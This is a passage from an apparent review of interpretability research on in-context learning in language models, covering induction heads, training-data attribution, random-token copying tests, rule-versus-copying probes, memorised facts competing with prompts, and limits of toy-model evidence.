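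Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by removing much of the training incentive to copy. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and ignored its loss at every position where a pair of neighbouring tokens repeated an earlier pair. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of positions at random, reached 93.5 per cent. The first model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens the researchers ignored, not how many.

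The model trained without the reward for copying was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require an answer from the model's own knowledge or processing, such as translation, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Part of the ordinary model's score came from prompts in which another example happened to have the right answer. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the model trained without the reward scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model scored 15.1 per cent. With those examples removed, both models began to improve at about the same time in training.

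A sudden rise in copying is therefore not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning. Weak copying could still help it develop, because the altered model formed some induction heads. The main comparison also used only one random seed for each kind of training.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed natural text with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, early in training. In models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters and equal training compute, this increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text. When Sabry and Belz removed each model's strongest induction heads, performance also dropped most in the models trained only on natural text, so more induction-head activity doesn't mean that a model's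 answers depend more on those heads.

### Tracing induction heads to training text

Toy experiments found that burstiness favours in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the corresponding texts in the training data of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample z, they estimated its influence on a chosen attention head:

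influence of z = −g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(head).

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the sample, and g(head) is the gradient of a measure of how well the head copies. Both are taken with respect to that head's weights only. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a small contribution from one sample moves the weights. A sample has a large influence if training on it changes the head's copying a lot.

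Influence scores are only estimates, so Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the models through the period in which induction heads form. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, computer code and meaningless strings of repeated characters. This fits the toy results, because in such text what followed a token last time is a good guide to what follows it now. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and induction scores still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the samples in the critical period, so no special batch of text triggered the change. Models with and without the influential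 samples eventually reached similar scores, so the repetitive text mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

In-context learning, measured by how much the loss falls over the course of a text, improved and worsened with the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence for the link between the two. The experiment establishes that changing the training text affects both, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, since repetitive text might also improve the score in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. Their score is also similar to the one that mainly reflected copying in the experiments of Yin and Steinhardt and of Şahin and colleagues. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they traced influential samples but did not retrain the models.

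### Memorised sequences or a symbolic algorithm

A model could succeed on a familiar kind of prompt because it saw similar text in training. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, therefore built four tasks from random token sequences that are very unlikely to appear in any training text. They added a translation task that combines a pattern in the prompt with stored knowledge, and a task in which the prompt contradicts stored knowledge by swapping the capitals of two countries. They tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and four Llama models, using 1,000 examples of each task.

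| Task with random tokens | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the token that followed a ten-token pattern | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with ten different random tokens inserted into the pattern each time | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Return the first of four words | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Return the second of four words | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Return the last of four words | 90.1% | 99.1% |
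| Give one of two labels, depending on which key word is present | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| The same, with ten distracting words | 66.9% | 71.8% |

The first row rules out recall of whole sequences as an explanation for copying. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters did almost as well, while the 70-million-parameter model scored only 4.8 per cent. Other rows show how limited the ability is. The larger Pythia model gave the second of the four words slightly less often than the 25 per cent expected from picking one at random.

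In the second row, the inserted tokens interrupt the pattern, but the last token before the answer is the same both times. An ideal induction head that matched only this token would still be right almost every time, so the lower scores suggest that the models also rely on matches with earlier tokens, as D'Angelo and colleagues' smoothed induction heads do.

Niu and colleagues also found that copying was less accurate for rarer tokens. They estimated rarity from a token's position in the tokenizer's list, where common character sequences tend to come first. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between this position and copying accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens shrank early in training but then levelled off, and it was similar for all model sizes that could do the task.

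They conclude that in-context learning is neither mere memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works the same way for any token. In their view, this refutes Olsson and colleagues' claim that the copying rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". It does for the model as a whole, but an induction head can only match the vectors it receives, and training adjusts the vectors of rare tokens less often. Anand and colleagues' toy networks had a similar limitation, since they could use the context for familiar tokens but not for untrained ones. Dependence on token frequency therefore limits where an induction head works, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one.

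Simple copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, around the time of the early jump, while translation improved gradually until late in training. A sudden change in one kind of in-context learning therefore does not reliably indicate when others will appear.

### Copying an example or applying a rule

Niu and colleagues' copying task has only one sensible answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a probe on which two strategies give different answers, which makes it closer to the toy experiments. In a prompt, "big" might add "-or" to a made-up word, "one" add "-um" and "many" add "-nak". The model sees that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um" and must then complete "big many wug", a combination it has not been shown. Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

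Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight clearly favoured the rule-based one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied, whereas a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applied the rules.

Yang and colleagues also examined training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They blocked attention from the answer position to either the misleading ending or the word "many", and compared how much each change shifted the model's preference. Blocking the ending had the larger effect at first. Blocking "many" had the larger effect from somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy on a four-way choice did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion. The model began to write the correct form without being given options at about 3.6 trillion. Several other models changed in the same order, although one older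 OLMo run switched back and forth.

Suppressing the easier strategy did not produce the harder one. In a 360-million-parameter model, penalising attention from ten copying heads almost stopped them from attending to the misleading ending, but the model never wrote the correct form. Training a larger model on synthetic documents that defined endings and then prompted for them did make it write correct forms.

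### A memorised fact against the prompt

In toy models, continued memorising can displace the use of context. Bryan Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives. Four of the name–city pairs used real names, such as Kaitlyn and Kingston, and four used invented strings. The questions contained no clue to the answer, so the model had to store each pair in its weights.

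The researchers then put a conflicting statement in the prompt, such as that Kaitlyn lives in the invented city of Kjheergg, and asked where Kaitlyn lives. The original model gave the city from the prompt all eight times. The fine-tuned model gave it four times, the memorised city twice and a garbled version of the invented name twice. For Kaitlyn, fine-tuning raised the probability of Kingston from almost nothing to about 89 per cent and lowered that of Kjheergg from almost 100 per cent to about 8 per cent.

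The model had memorised only six of the eight pairs. For those six, it gave two memorised answers, two garbled ones and two from the prompt. For the two pairs it had not memorised, it followed the prompt both times. This fits the researchers' gating theory, in which a model uses stored answers where they have become reliable, but eight questions are too few to establish a general pattern.

The strange city name probably also mattered. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model almost always answered "Toronto". Niu and colleagues' results with rare tokens suggest why an unfamiliar string would be harder to copy. The experiment therefore shows that memorisation can override a prompt in a real language model, but it is not evidence that in-context learning fades during ordinary pretraining.

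### Flipped labels

Earlier work changed the labels in few-shot prompts to compare the influence of stored knowledge and context. According to Niu and colleagues, Min and colleagues claimed in 2022 that models can often classify correctly even when the examples have random labels. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that small models depended heavily on what labels normally mean, while large ones could learn labels with unrelated meanings. Pan and colleagues' 2023 distinction between recognising a task and learning a new one accounts for both results, since random labels prevent only the learning of a new task.

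Later experiments indicate that a model's ability to follow new labels depends on training as well as size. Bryan Chan and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues' tests with reversed labels were inconclusive for small models, which seemed to have too little stored knowledge for the prompt to contradict. After fine-tuning gave Gemini Nano that knowledge, the model sometimes followed it instead of the prompt. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on exercises that defined terms and then used them, which made it better at following invented or swapped labels on three new datasets.

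Şahin and colleagues found another problem with this kind of test. On three sentence-level tasks, their ordinary model averaged 39.2 per cent with standard prompts but only 4.7 per cent when no example had the same label as the query. The model may have needed the right label to appear somewhere in the prompt, as the hybrid strategy does in toy networks. Random labels still provide this help if the right label is among them.

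### Objections to generalising from toys

One objection is that toy models develop circuits that suit only their own task. For example, small attention-only transformers can be trained on sequences of six random letters repeated four times. An induction head could predict everything after the first six letters, but these transformers can also learn to suppress the current letter and other recent ones, which helps because the task uses so few letters. This suppression causes errors on valid sequences that contain double letters. Two such networks with similar test losses can also continue an unusual sequence in completely different ways.

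A defender of toy models can reply that these circuits follow from regularities in the task, so researchers can check whether text has the same regularities. Ruling out a few tokens helps little when the vocabulary has tens of thousands, but repeated phrases are common in text, and induction heads do form in language models. Sabry and Belz also cite work that found heads in language models that suppress copying, a counterpart to the suppression seen in toy models. This reply justifies using toy models to suggest what to look for, but not assuming that a circuit will carry over without checking.

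Another objection is that text has no clear boundary between memorising and generalising. A toy experiment has K training tasks, and any other task is new. A prompt for a language model may not appear verbatim in the training data but still resemble thousands of training documents. Niu and colleagues also count reliance on similar patterns of words as memorisation, and cite estimates that between 1 and 45 per cent of the material in various benchmarks had leaked into training data.

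Defenders can separate in-context learning from memorised shortcuts in particular tests, as Niu and colleagues did with random tokens and Yang and colleagues did with invented endings. They can also point out that toy networks, such as those of Park and colleagues, often mix the two. Separating them is still difficult for ordinary prompts, because a test with random tokens is itself a toy task given to a larger model.

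Large models may also use many circuits at once. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a paper on factual recall, describes Li and colleagues' finding that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in eight small language models, removing the MLP from the layer with the strongest induction head harmed copying at least as much as removing the head. Yang and colleagues could not attribute most of the effect of blocking attention to any set of five heads.

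Singh and colleagues found redundant heads in toy models too, so defenders can answer that researchers should intervene on whole groups of heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. A 3-billion-parameter model also became much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to do part of the task. Changing the training data or the loss, as Chen, Luo and Pan did and as Şahin and colleagues did, avoids having to find every relevant head, but it can also alter other circuits.
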